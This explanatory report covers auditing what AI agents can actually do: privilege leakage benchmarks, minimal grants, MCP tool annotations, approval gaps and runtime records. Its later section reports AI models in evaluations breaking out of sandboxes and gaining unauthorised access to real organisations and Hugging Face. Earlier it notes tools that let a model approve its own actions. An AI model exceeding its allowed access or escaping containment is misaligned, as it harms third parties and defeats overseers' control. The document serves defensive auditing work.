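Once the entries are complete, an auditor can estimate how much of the privilege is unnecessary, usually by comparing what an account is allowed to do with what it has done. One study cited by Parkinson and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privilege than they needed. But logs don't always show which permissions are needed. As Silverlock points out, an unused permission may exist for a rare recovery procedure, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

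Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to measure defences, the systems that decide whether an agent's proposed call may run. Ajar tests them on calls that the agent never made, so it does not depend on logs of use. Its 97 tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each task has a reference solution, a list of calls that completes it. Ajar replays the solution step by step, and at each step it proposes further calls and records whether the defence would allow them.

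Some of the proposed calls are necessary for the task. Others use an irrelevant tool, the wrong account, a missing argument or an amount outside the proper range, or they are calls that an attack in AgentDojo is trying to trigger. The researchers generated 10,471 tests in this way. They gave each unnecessary call a weight according to whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or money. A harmless read has weight 1, and an irreversible payment has weight 27. The main score is:

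leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls proposed

Suppose during the kettle refund Ajar proposes reading two unrelated orders, with weight 1 each, and refunding a stranger's order, with weight 27. A defence that allows both reads but blocks the refund has a leakage of 2/29, or 7%. If it blocks the reads and allows the refund, its leakage is 27/29, or 93%. A defence could reach zero leakage by blocking everything, so Ajar also reports sufficiency, the average share of a task's necessary calls that the defence allows.

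The table shows the results for each defence with Anthropic's Sonnet-5 as the underlying model, then the results for two simple rules, included for comparison. An attack counts as open if the defence would allow every call the attack needs.

| Defence or rule | How it decides | Leakage | Sufficiency | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 |
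| CaMeL | Software checks where each argument came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 |
| Progent | A model writes a list of allowed calls and updates it during the task | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 |
| AC4A | A model writes an access policy once per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 |
| Tool names only | Allows the tools that the task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
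| Exact arguments | Allows only the arguments in an answer key | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |

The two comparison rules give the best evidence for stating privileges per action. A perfect choice of tools still leaves more than a third of the weighted surplus open, while restricting the arguments removes almost all of it. The second rule shows only what is possible in principle, because it requires knowing the correct answers to future tickets, which no real shop does.

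The ranking of the first four defences means little, because their confidence intervals overlap. Progent and AC4A differ in leakage by less than one percentage point, but an agent completed 87.6% of the ordinary tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Measured leakage also depends on which steps are counted. Progent narrows its list as a task proceeds, and its leakage falls to 3.4% if every step counts, rather than only the first step at which Ajar proposes each call.

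Auto mode scored clearly higher than the others, but the comparison is not quite fair. Anthropic designed it to block destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, a narrower goal than blocking everything a task does not need. In the experiment with paid testers, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Sharma and colleagues could also test it only on calls its own agent agreed to make, and they had to put each proposed call into the agent's instructions to get an answer.

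AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for which calls a task needs. The other 73% rest on the researchers' rules, which count a call as unnecessary if it reaches the goal through a tool that the reference solution doesn't use. The weights are also debatable, although the ranking largely held under five other sets. A shop that fears leaks more than wrong refunds would probably give reading strangers' orders a weight well above 1.

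### When no set of privileges is the smallest

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that there is often no single smallest set of privileges sufficient for a task. Defining surplus as privilege beyond what a task needs may lead a signer to claim that an agent has the "least privilege" for its job, but that claim assumes such a set exists.

Xu calls one grant smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first allows and more. A grant is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller grant is sufficient. Suppose the refund agent only has to look up a delivery date in this week's orders, and the shop has two database accounts available. One can read all orders but change none, while the other can read and change only this week's orders. Both are sufficient, and neither is smaller, because each allows something the other does not.

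Xu measured how often a task has more than one minimal grant, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of which permissions authorise which operations. He generated tasks by grouping related operations and calculated every minimal grant for each. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one, depending on the type of access. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%, so the result depends heavily on how a company divides up its permissions. The tasks did not come from real agents, so the percentages may not apply to the tasks that agents actually perform.

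In one of the Google cases, the task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service, and either of two permissions is sufficient. The bigquery permission covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, across 10 services. The cloud-platform.read-only permission covers 565 operations, 61 of which change something, across 27 services. Someone worried about how widely an intruder could look around would do better with bigquery, while someone worried about damage would do better with cloud-platform.read-only.

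Scoring the grants on a single scale hides such choices. Microsoft assigns its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4. For one task in Xu's data, two minimal permissions both have level 4, although one covers 355 operations and the other 11. Xu also compared pairs of minimal grants for the same task on four measures: total operations, operations that change something, services covered, and whether they include administrative functions. At least two measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the Google pairs and for 15.7% and 23.4% of the pairs in Microsoft's two main types of access.

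A minimal grant can be a poor choice. Six AI models chose from lists containing both minimal and larger grants, and 99.0% of their 1,708 choices were minimal. But in 22.1% of all choices, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on one.

A record should therefore claim only that a grant is minimal for a stated task, given a named list of available permissions. An auditor can't check this just by removing permissions one at a time, because a narrower permission might replace one that the task seems to require. The record should also list the other minimal grants and the reason for choosing this one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right because that person will have to answer for the choice. The shop may also be able to avoid the choice by using a policy engine to limit the agent to the one lookup on either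 account, provided the agent can't use the account by another route.

### Wrong labels

In the BigQuery example, the permission with "read-only" in its name covers 61 operations that Xu counts as changing something. He classified operations mainly by the type of web request they use, so some of the 61 may be harmless. But a collector that relied on the name would record a read-only limit that nobody had checked.

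A wrong label also undermines every rule that uses it. Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that no agent may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. They show that their design enforces such rules whatever the model does, but only if the labels are correct. If someone labels a tool with an external channel as having none, the system will permit the combination that the rule forbids. In the shop, customers' tickets are untrusted input and the orders are sensitive data. If the shop labels ask_helper "internal", the agent passes the check and can still send the orders out by e-mail.

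Tool descriptions can cause the same problem without formal labels, because models read them when generating policies. Sharma and colleagues did not edit AgentDojo's descriptions, since doing so would have changed the policies that the defences generated.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model propose labels from a tool's description and code. Ordinary software would then check each label against the tool's declared scopes and, where the code is available, look for operations that write data or use the network. They present this as a research question and have not tested it. Until such checks exist, each entry should record who assigned each label and what evidence they used. A description of the tool is not enough evidence for labeling ask_helper "internal", because the correct label depends on the helper's own credentials.

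## The chain of parties between the agent and each effect

The right label for ask_helper depends on the helper's credentials, which the tool's entry does not show. Other entries have the same gap. For example, whether issue_refund can pay out more than a customer spent depends on a server, a payment company and a database, each controlled by someone else. The trust path of an effect is the chain of parties, credentials and software between the agent and that effect. The record is correct only if every part of that chain works as assumed.

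### A refund and an order change

For every link in a path, the record should state who controls it, how other links identify it, who can change it without telling the shop, and what happens if it misbehaves. Suppose a software vendor runs the refund server. A $450 refund, which needs a person's approval, then has this path:

| Link | Who controls it | How others identify it | Who can change it without notice | If it misbehaves |
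|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that hosts it | A model name in the runtime's settings | That company, unless the shop has fixed a version | It requests refunds that nobody is owed |
| Runtime | The shop | The payment token it sends | The shop's administrators | It skips the $200 check or the request for approval |
| Approver | Customer support | A staff login | Whoever manages the staff list | Someone approves without looking at the order |
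| Refund server | The vendor | Its web address | The vendor | It ignores the order's price, or keeps the payment token for later use |
| Order database | The shop | Its network address | Anyone with write access | It gives the refund server a wrong price |
| Payment company | The payment company | Its web address | The payment company | It pays the wrong person, or pays twice |

The refund server takes the price from the order database, and the refund agent can edit orders there with the stray write token. The check on the agent's refunds therefore depends partly on data the agent can change. The database is easy to overlook because no money passes through it.

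The path to an order change is shorter. The model writes a program, run_code executes it, the program reads the write token from its environment, and the database accepts the token. The shop controls every link except the model, but the path has no approver and no policy check. The database logs the account behind the token, not the agent that presented it. Anyone who can edit the code runner's environment can swap in a broader token, and the settings page won't show the change. If the model misbehaves, only the token's scope and the network route limit the damage.

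Companies often check agents' calls at a gateway. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports on a talk by Michael Schwartz, head of the identity-software vendor Gluu, who argued that checking only there means trusting all traffic beyond it. He wants a policy engine in each service. Vendors like Gluu would benefit from that, but the refund agent is an example in his favor. The program in run_code can connect to the database without passing through a gateway, so the database has to check those calls itself.

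Two paths can also lead to the same effect. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. One tool goes through the personnel system, which sends notifications and writes an audit log. Another writes directly to the employee database and bypasses the usual validation. A record that listed only effects would have the same entry for both tools.

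### The confused deputy

A link in the chain can cause harm even though its code works as written. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a computer that many customers shared. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

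The billing records were in the same directory. A customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the compiler passed that name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had used its own permission on behalf of a customer who had no right to change the file.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to state which one it was using for which file. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved this. The directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have had good reason to write there. The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to hand over a reference that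 both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no such reference to give. (Hardy calls the reference a "capability", a much narrower meaning than in "capability state".)

The refund agent is a deputy for every customer who writes to it. Suppose a customer asks for order details and gives a stranger's order number. The customer has no right to see that order, but query_orders uses a database account that can read every order. The agent can look up the order and have the helper e-mail the stranger's address to the customer.

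The shop could change query_orders so that each call carries a token belonging to the customer who wrote the ticket. The database would then return only that customer's orders, whereas the current version gives anyone who writes a ticket access to every order in the shop. The two versions would look identical in a tool list because the tool's name, description and arguments would stay the same and only the identity behind the call would change.

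The same fix does not work for issue_refund, because customers have no right to issue their own refunds. The agent has to use the shop's authority, so some party in the chain must check that the order belongs to the customer who complained. No party in the shop's chain does this, because the enforced scope allows refunds on any paid order. Using a person's own account is not always safer either, because the agent then gets all of that person's access. The record should therefore contain both the account whose rights apply and the person the agent is acting for.

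A similar problem arises when an MCP server has to store data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server returns a handle, a string that the model includes in later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat the handle only as a name and to check the caller's rights on every call. Without that check, anyone who learned the handle for another customer's basket could use the basket.

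Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An auditor should therefore want a new snapshot after credentials change, even if no software has changed.

### How servers announce their tools

A runtime gets the list of tools an MCP server offers by sending a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and the arguments it accepts. The server may also include annotations, which are short statements about how the tool behaves.

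The specification dated 28 July 2026 changed the rules for this exchange. Granados (2026) described it in September as the latest version in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, an Agentic AI Foundation article. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the specification removed sessions from the protocol and no longer allows a server's list to vary between connections. This helps auditors because the agent and a collector that connects separately should now receive the same list.

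The collector and the agent will receive the same tool list only if they present the same credentials. The specification lets a server leave out tools that the caller's token does not cover, so a collector that uses an administrator's token may record tools the agent can't use, or miss some that it can. The collector should request the list with the agent's credential, and the snapshot should identify that credential.

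The list can also be out of date. Each reply includes how long the runtime may reuse it, which is five minutes in the specification's example. During that time the model may see a tool that the server has withdrawn. A server can send a notice when its list changes, but the specification only recommends this, and the notice goes only to clients that have subscribed. If the vendor rewrites the code behind issue_refund but keeps the same name, description and arguments, the list does not change, so the server has no change to report.

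The record needs to include the server's address and operator because names alone do not identify the server. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search" and may even share a server name, which the specification advises clients not to rely on to tell servers apart.

### Why "read-only" is a claim

MCP has four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If the server's author omits them, clients should assume the worst, for example that the tool may be destructive. Even when the annotations are present, clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

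In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledged that a server can be marked read-only and still delete the user's files. They recommend network controls or sandboxing when someone needs a guarantee. According to the post, one of the protocol's creators had asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust.

An annotation shows an auditor only what the server's author claimed about the tool. The snapshot should attribute the annotation to that author and list any evidence of the tool's actual behaviour separately. If the two conflict, the shop can raise the specific discrepancy with the vendor.

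Many tools have no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found annotation fields in wide use. But they judged the annotation vocabulary too coarse to express fully what a runtime needs to know, such as whether it can undo a call.

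### What tools do compared with what they claim

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code across 2,214 Python servers. Of the 19,200 tools they extracted, 17,030 had a description to compare, and 1,907 of those descriptions (11.2%) did not match the code. At least one mismatch occurred on 775 servers (35%). One tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

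Only some mismatches widen an agent's reach. In the most common type, 35.4% of the cases, the description overstated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools (2.8% of those with descriptions). Some of the other mismatches also matter for reach, including undisclosed functions and tools that perform a different task from the one described.

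The researchers' software collected each tool's code without running the tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the code with the tool's description. On 400 pairs that people had checked, the model found only 47% of the real mismatches when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were not real. The final method asks both questions and has the model resolve any disagreement between the two answers.

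Human reviewers found 8 errors among 200 tools that method had flagged and 5 among 200 it had cleared. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 13% of the descriptions are wrong rather than 11.2%. The mismatches are concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of them, so an auditor can learn something from which server is in the path before reading its code.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents an audit program and does not survey how often tools misstate what they do. The program searches code and tool descriptions for signs of risky access. It can also run a server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record which files, commands and network connections it uses. It flagged 367 of the 491 poisoned tool descriptions in a benchmark. The paper's "100%" detection rate counts only samples with explicit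 signs of risky access.

They also tried the program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code caught only two, because the program could not analyse the other seven, which were in JavaScript. Running the servers caught all nine. This is some support for observing behaviour, but the test had no harmless servers for comparison. Five of the nine also received the same risk score, 60.7, despite different flaws, so the program may have reacted to something they had in common.

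### When nobody asks the approver

A path can lack an approver even though the software at both ends seems to allow for one. MCP offers two ways to request a person's approval before a destructive call. The runtime can request it before forwarding the call, or the server can send a question for the runtime to pass on to the user. The server cannot detect whether the runtime has already requested approval.

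Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined confirmation steps in both MCP servers and the clients that connect models to them. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They also read the code of 41 open-source clients. In a default installation, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. The other 16 were kits for developers, who may add a step themselves. One server's developer had switched off its confirmation by default on the grounds that MCP clients ask anyway.

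When the researchers paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 applications, the tool would run without anyone's approval in 60.7% of the pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, reduced the share to 47.5%. These figures describe default settings, but an operator can often turn approval on.

A question to the user may also fail to reach them. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that prompt the user by default before acting. If the runtime cannot pass the question on, 38 of them do not act and 30 act anyway. The other 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can supply, so the model can approve its own action.

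If every runtime prompted for approval of each tool not marked as safe, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Users would also see many more prompts. Among pairs with tools that looked destructive but were not, the share in which someone has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

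For the refund agent, the record should identify the program that sends customer support the approval request for a $450 refund and state what that program does if nobody responds. The "Approval required" label on the settings page doesn't include either detail.

### Sub-agents and their parents

An agent (the parent) can start another agent (its sub-agent) and give it part of a task. Operators generally want a sub-agent to have no more authority than its parent, and a reader should be able to check this from the record.

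The test has to compare what the parent and the sub-agent may each do directly, which Miller calls permission, rather than what each can reach. The closure calculation counts whatever a sub-agent will do on request as part of the parent's reach, so a sub-agent that carries out every request would pass a test based on reach no matter how many credentials it had.

For each privilege of the sub-agent, the record should identify the parent's privilege from which it comes and give both entries in full. Suppose the shop has added a daily cap on refunds and made the agent's access expire each evening. The refund agent starts a sub-agent to handle complaints about kettles:

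| Field | Refund agent | Sub-agent | Within the parent's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund | Refund | Yes |
| Scope | Any paid order | Kettle orders | Yes |
| Limit per call | $200 without approval | $100 without approval | Yes |
| Total | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | Only if both count towards the same total |
| Approval above the limit | A person in customer support | The refund agent | Not above $200 |
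| Expiry | This evening | In a week | No |

The sub-agent fails, although its scope and per-call limit are narrower than the parent's. The row for the total is the easiest to misread. Ten sub-agents with separate counters could refund $10,000 a day without any of them exceeding the parent's cap. The record has to show which agents share a counter and which program keeps it.

The check also requires a separate credential for each agent. If the parent gives the sub-agent its own token, the sub-agent gets all the access the token allows, and the payment company cannot tell which agent made a call. The record should state whether the sub-agent's access ends when the shop withdraws the parent's. If the parent can start sub-agents after the snapshot, the record should include the most access it can give them.

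Some of the helper's privileges do not come from its parent. The shop gave the helper an e-mail account, and the refund agent has no matching privilege. This division of work may be sensible, but it makes the helper a deputy that sends e-mail at the refund agent's request, and a customer's ticket can influence those requests. The record should list such privileges separately and name the party that granted each one.

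### A server run by another company

If the vendor refuses to show the shop how its refund server works, the record can still give the vendor's name, the server's address and the tool list received that day, but the shop can't inspect what the server does with a request. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same limit with a flight booking. The caller sees a single operation, but the provider runs a workflow of further operations "of unknown depth". If a call times out inside that workflow, the caller may be unable to find out whether it took effect. A runtime that gets no reply about a $45 refund might send the request again, and the customer could receive $90.

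Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose treating other companies' tool servers as software dependencies. For each tool, a reviewer would record whether it brings data in or sends data out and where the trust boundaries lie. Logs of actual runs were still needed to establish that data had passed from one tool to another. The shop can log what it sends to the vendor and what comes back, but not what the vendor forwards to others.

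The vendor receives the payment token with every refund. The record should therefore state that the vendor can do anything the token permits, with or without a request from the agent, until the token expires or someone cancels it. It should also list everything the shop sends in a call as disclosed to the vendor. The shop can reduce both risks without seeing the vendor's code by limiting what the token permits and sending less data. If the payment company rejects any refund larger than the original payment, the shop no longer has to rely on the vendor to check the amount.

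This limit does not cover what the vendor's server can do with the vendor's own accounts. For example, if the server can also send text messages, the agent might be able to trigger them, and the shop's credentials and settings would not show this. The snapshot should list such effects as unknown in its coverage statement, which records what the collector could not see or did not check.

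## How a runtime record differs from a configuration review, a parts list and an action log

If an insurer asked the shop tomorrow what its refund agent can do, the shop would probably send a document it already had. That might be notes from a review of the agent's settings, a list of installed software or a log of the agent's calls. Each of these has a different source, so each can establish something different. The write token in the code runner's environment is a useful test case:

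| Document | What its author looks at | What it can establish | What it would contain about the write token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration review | Settings, policies and sometimes code | What someone intended to allow | Nothing, unless the reviewer opens the code runner's settings |
| Bill of materials (a parts list) | Installed components | What the system consists of | The library that connects to the database, but not the token |
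| Action log | Calls, as they happen | What the agent did | Nothing until the agent uses the token |
| Runtime record | The running system | What was possible at that time | The token, its scope and the network route that makes it usable |

### The case for reviewing the settings

A configuration review is the strongest alternative to a runtime record, and for many shops it will be the better first step. The reviewer needs only copies of the files, so nobody has to give an outsider a login to the live system or risk disturbing real orders. Two reviewers with the same files should reach the same conclusions, and once someone has written the review as a program, the shop can repeat it after every change with almost no effort.

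A configuration review can also cover situations that have not arisen yet. If the settings let anyone in customer support approve large refunds, a reviewer can work out in October that temporary staff hired for Christmas will be able to do so. A collector that runs in October can detect only the staff who already work there.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that many dangerous changes to an agent are visible in its configuration before they cause an incident. A reviewer who compares the old and new configuration files before a release can stop a bad change. A runtime record can show the change only after it is live, and by then the agent may have used it.

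In a configuration review, the reviewer has to infer from a setting what effects the agent can have. This is harder than it looks, even for well-known products with documented modes.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

AuthorityLens, a September 2026 preprint by Chen and colleagues, compared the modes of three coding agents with what each mode actually allows. The study covered 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, whose source code is public.

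The researchers first wrote a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project folder. The largest group, 146 outcomes, concerns files and their contents. Others concern running programs, networks, user accounts, software releases, databases and business records. Each outcome has a written criterion for success. Releasing a new version of an application counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. The criteria mostly concern the result rather than the tool, so deleting a file counts whether it is done with a typed command or a special delete function.

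For each outcome, they looked for the minimal groups of parties able to bring it about. A party can be the user, the model that does the work (the assistant) or another model that reviews its requests. A group is sufficient if the system's rules let its members produce the outcome without anyone else's help, and minimal if losing any one member would make it insufficient.

In the shop, the refund agent alone is a minimal group for reading an order. For a single refund of $450, the minimal group is the agent and one person in customer support. But if the refund server accepts several refunds on one order, the agent can send three refunds of $150 without anyone's approval, even though the approval rule works as the settings page describes. The minimal group for refunding a customer $450 in total is then the agent alone.

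Chen and colleagues summarise each configuration with two numbers. One is the share of the 599 outcomes that the configuration can produce. The other is the average number of parties needed, counting the smallest group for each outcome that is possible at all. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and needs the user's approval for another 279, while 2 are out of reach. The share is therefore 597/599, or 99.7%, and the average is:

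(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.47

The results for all 13 configurations are below. In Gemini CLI, "Review" means that an additional model checks the assistant's requests.

| Configuration | One party is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Out of reach | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex: Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex: Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
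| OpenCode: Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode: Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI: Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI: Default, Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI: Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini CLI: Auto-edit, Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini CLI: Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI: Yolo, Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
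| Gemini CLI: Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini CLI: Plan, Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Codex's Full Access mode raises the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it lets the assistant produce all of them alone. In the other two modes, the assistant can produce 53% of the outcomes alone. A reviewer who asked only what the agent could do would see almost no difference between the modes, and would miss that the user can no longer veto any outcome in Full Access.

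"Plan" mode has different effects in Gemini CLI and OpenCode. In Gemini CLI, it removes the shell and cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. In OpenCode, the assistant keeps the shell and can also pass work to other agents that have one, so Plan and Build allow the same 537 outcomes without anyone's approval. A company that required agents to run in "Plan mode" would get a strong restriction from Gemini CLI, but OpenCode would block none of these 599 outcomes.

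Labels on individual parties can also be misleading. In Codex's Auto mode, a reviewing model replaces the user as approver. Its permission profile is configured as read-only. The researchers found 134 outcomes that it could produce by itself, of which 104 are reads, but 27 change something, such as the state of a terminal session.

The study also measured what happens when an agent starts other agents. In Codex, a new assistant inherits the access of the agent that started it, so both can act alone without anyone else's agreement. OpenCode's Explore agent, meant for looking around a codebase, can produce all 537 outcomes on its own. Chen and colleagues call this replication and contrast it with separation, where the extra party has to take part before anything happens. A diagram of either arrangement would have the same number of boxes, so counting them would not show whether the extra party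 has to take part.

The researchers read the source code of fixed versions of each product and carried out the operations in controlled environments with invented data. They demonstrated each of the 599 outcomes at least once. Their claims that a group was the smallest possible are less certain, because they had to argue that no smaller group would do. If they missed a route, the configuration can do more than the table shows, or needs fewer parties. They also gave every outcome the same weight and counted each approver as one party, even if it approves carelessly. Human approvers accept most permission prompts, as the researchers note, so an average of 2.84 should not be read as a safety score.

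AuthorityLens partly supports the case for configuration reviews, because much of the work consisted of reading code before anything went wrong. But it had to examine far more than the names of modes, and it produced 7,787 separate findings (599 outcomes for each of 13 configurations). A review that thorough takes much more work than an ordinary one, and few buyers of an agent could do it.

### Whether one moment shows too little

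Chen and colleagues object to judging a system by a single snapshot. They distinguish a configuration (the settings and rules that stay fixed) from a runtime state (one of the situations that can arise under it). Agents start and stop, so an outcome that is impossible in one state may be possible in another under the same configuration. The analysis therefore covers every state the configuration permits.

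The shop could easily run into this problem. A collector that ran at three in the morning, when nobody in customer support was logged in, would find no route for refunding $450 in one call. That route would be open by nine o'clock, although nobody had changed a setting.

For cases like this, the record can count an approver as available if they could log in, just as it should include an agent's ability to find new tools or start sub-agents. There may also be fewer states to consider than it seems. Chen and colleagues prove that even if a configuration permits infinitely many states, a finite selection is enough to calculate both of their summary numbers exactly, because each outcome needs only one state in which its smallest group succeeds. For their list, 599 well-chosen states would always be enough. An auditor still has to find those states, because the proof guarantees only that they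 exist.

A stronger reply to the objection is that the study fixes the environment for each outcome, including the available credentials, account rights, installed software and network connections. This is sensible for comparing products, since differences might otherwise come from the test machine. But the refund agent's unwanted reach comes from these parts of the environment. No analysis of a code runner's permitted states will reveal that someone at one particular shop left a write token in the runner's environment.

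Inspecting the running system finds the token more directly, but analysing the configuration is a better way to learn what could happen next. A shop that has only inspected the running system should put a date and time on its claim and not extend it to "this configuration". The 3 a.m. snapshot would be accurate, but an insurer who took it to describe the working day would be wrong about large refunds.

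### Test environments with an open route

Several AI companies learned in the summer of 2026 that they had been wrong about what their own models could access. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew.

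Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that internet access was "unintentionally made available". OpenAI, another Irregular customer, reported that its models were also told in one of Irregular's tests that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had given it to them. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

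Part of the problem was that nobody had written down, in a form both companies could check, what the environment could access. Anthropic mentions a misunderstanding between the two companies as well as a misconfiguration. Irregular notes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with customers. Their published accounts still differ in places. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents.

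Trying to open a connection from inside the machine would have revealed the misconfiguration without anyone knowing which setting was wrong. A configuration reviewer who opened the right file with the right question in mind would also have found it, but the people involved had no reason to suspect that file. Anthropic concluded that careful validation of all internet access paths beforehand would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

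A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense (the configuration of the environment itself)". It now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by having the model try to get out under close human supervision.

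The logs of these tests were a poor guide to what had been possible. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved six of those runs, about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the incidents usually occurred late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Someone who read a few hundred logs would very probably have found nothing wrong.

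Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and described a new search covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for a model to examine. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic was using the models' actions to work out whether they had internet access, which someone could have recorded in a line or two before each test.

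A runtime record would not have been enough in another incident from the same summer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A record would have listed that access correctly, but the model could still have misused it.

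OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages. The models escaped through flaws, at least one of them previously unknown. A record from the day before would probably have listed only the package connection, which would have been consistent with what people knew at the time but would have understated what the models could do.

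### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company with an SBOM can quickly check whether it uses that library. Newer formats for AI systems also list the model and its training data, and describe how developers built the model.

An SBOM for the refund agent might list a library that sends e-mail, but not whether the agent can use it without approval. This is the gap that Dutta and Moharir want to close. AgentRiskBOM refers to the existing lists for components and adds fields for what they call the agent's "declared authority envelope": its tools, credentials, approvals, memory and connections to other agents. "Declared" is the important word. Here is how the shop might fill in some of the fields, compared with what an inspection of the running system would find:

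| Fields in AgentRiskBOM | What the shop would declare | What a runtime record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, with permissions and side effects | Five tools; query_orders is read-only | Also changing orders, by way of run_code |
| Credential scope | The payment token and a read-only database account | Also the forgotten write token |
| Autonomy and approval | Approval above $200 | Whether anything enforces the limit, and who can approve |
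| Code, network access and sandboxing | Code runs in a sandbox | Which addresses code in the sandbox can connect to |
| Data sources and memory | The order database; how long the agent keeps data | Also the orders already in the model's input |
| Other agents | The refund agent may ask the helper | Also the helper's e-mail account |
| Logging | The runtime logs every call | Which routes produce no log entry |
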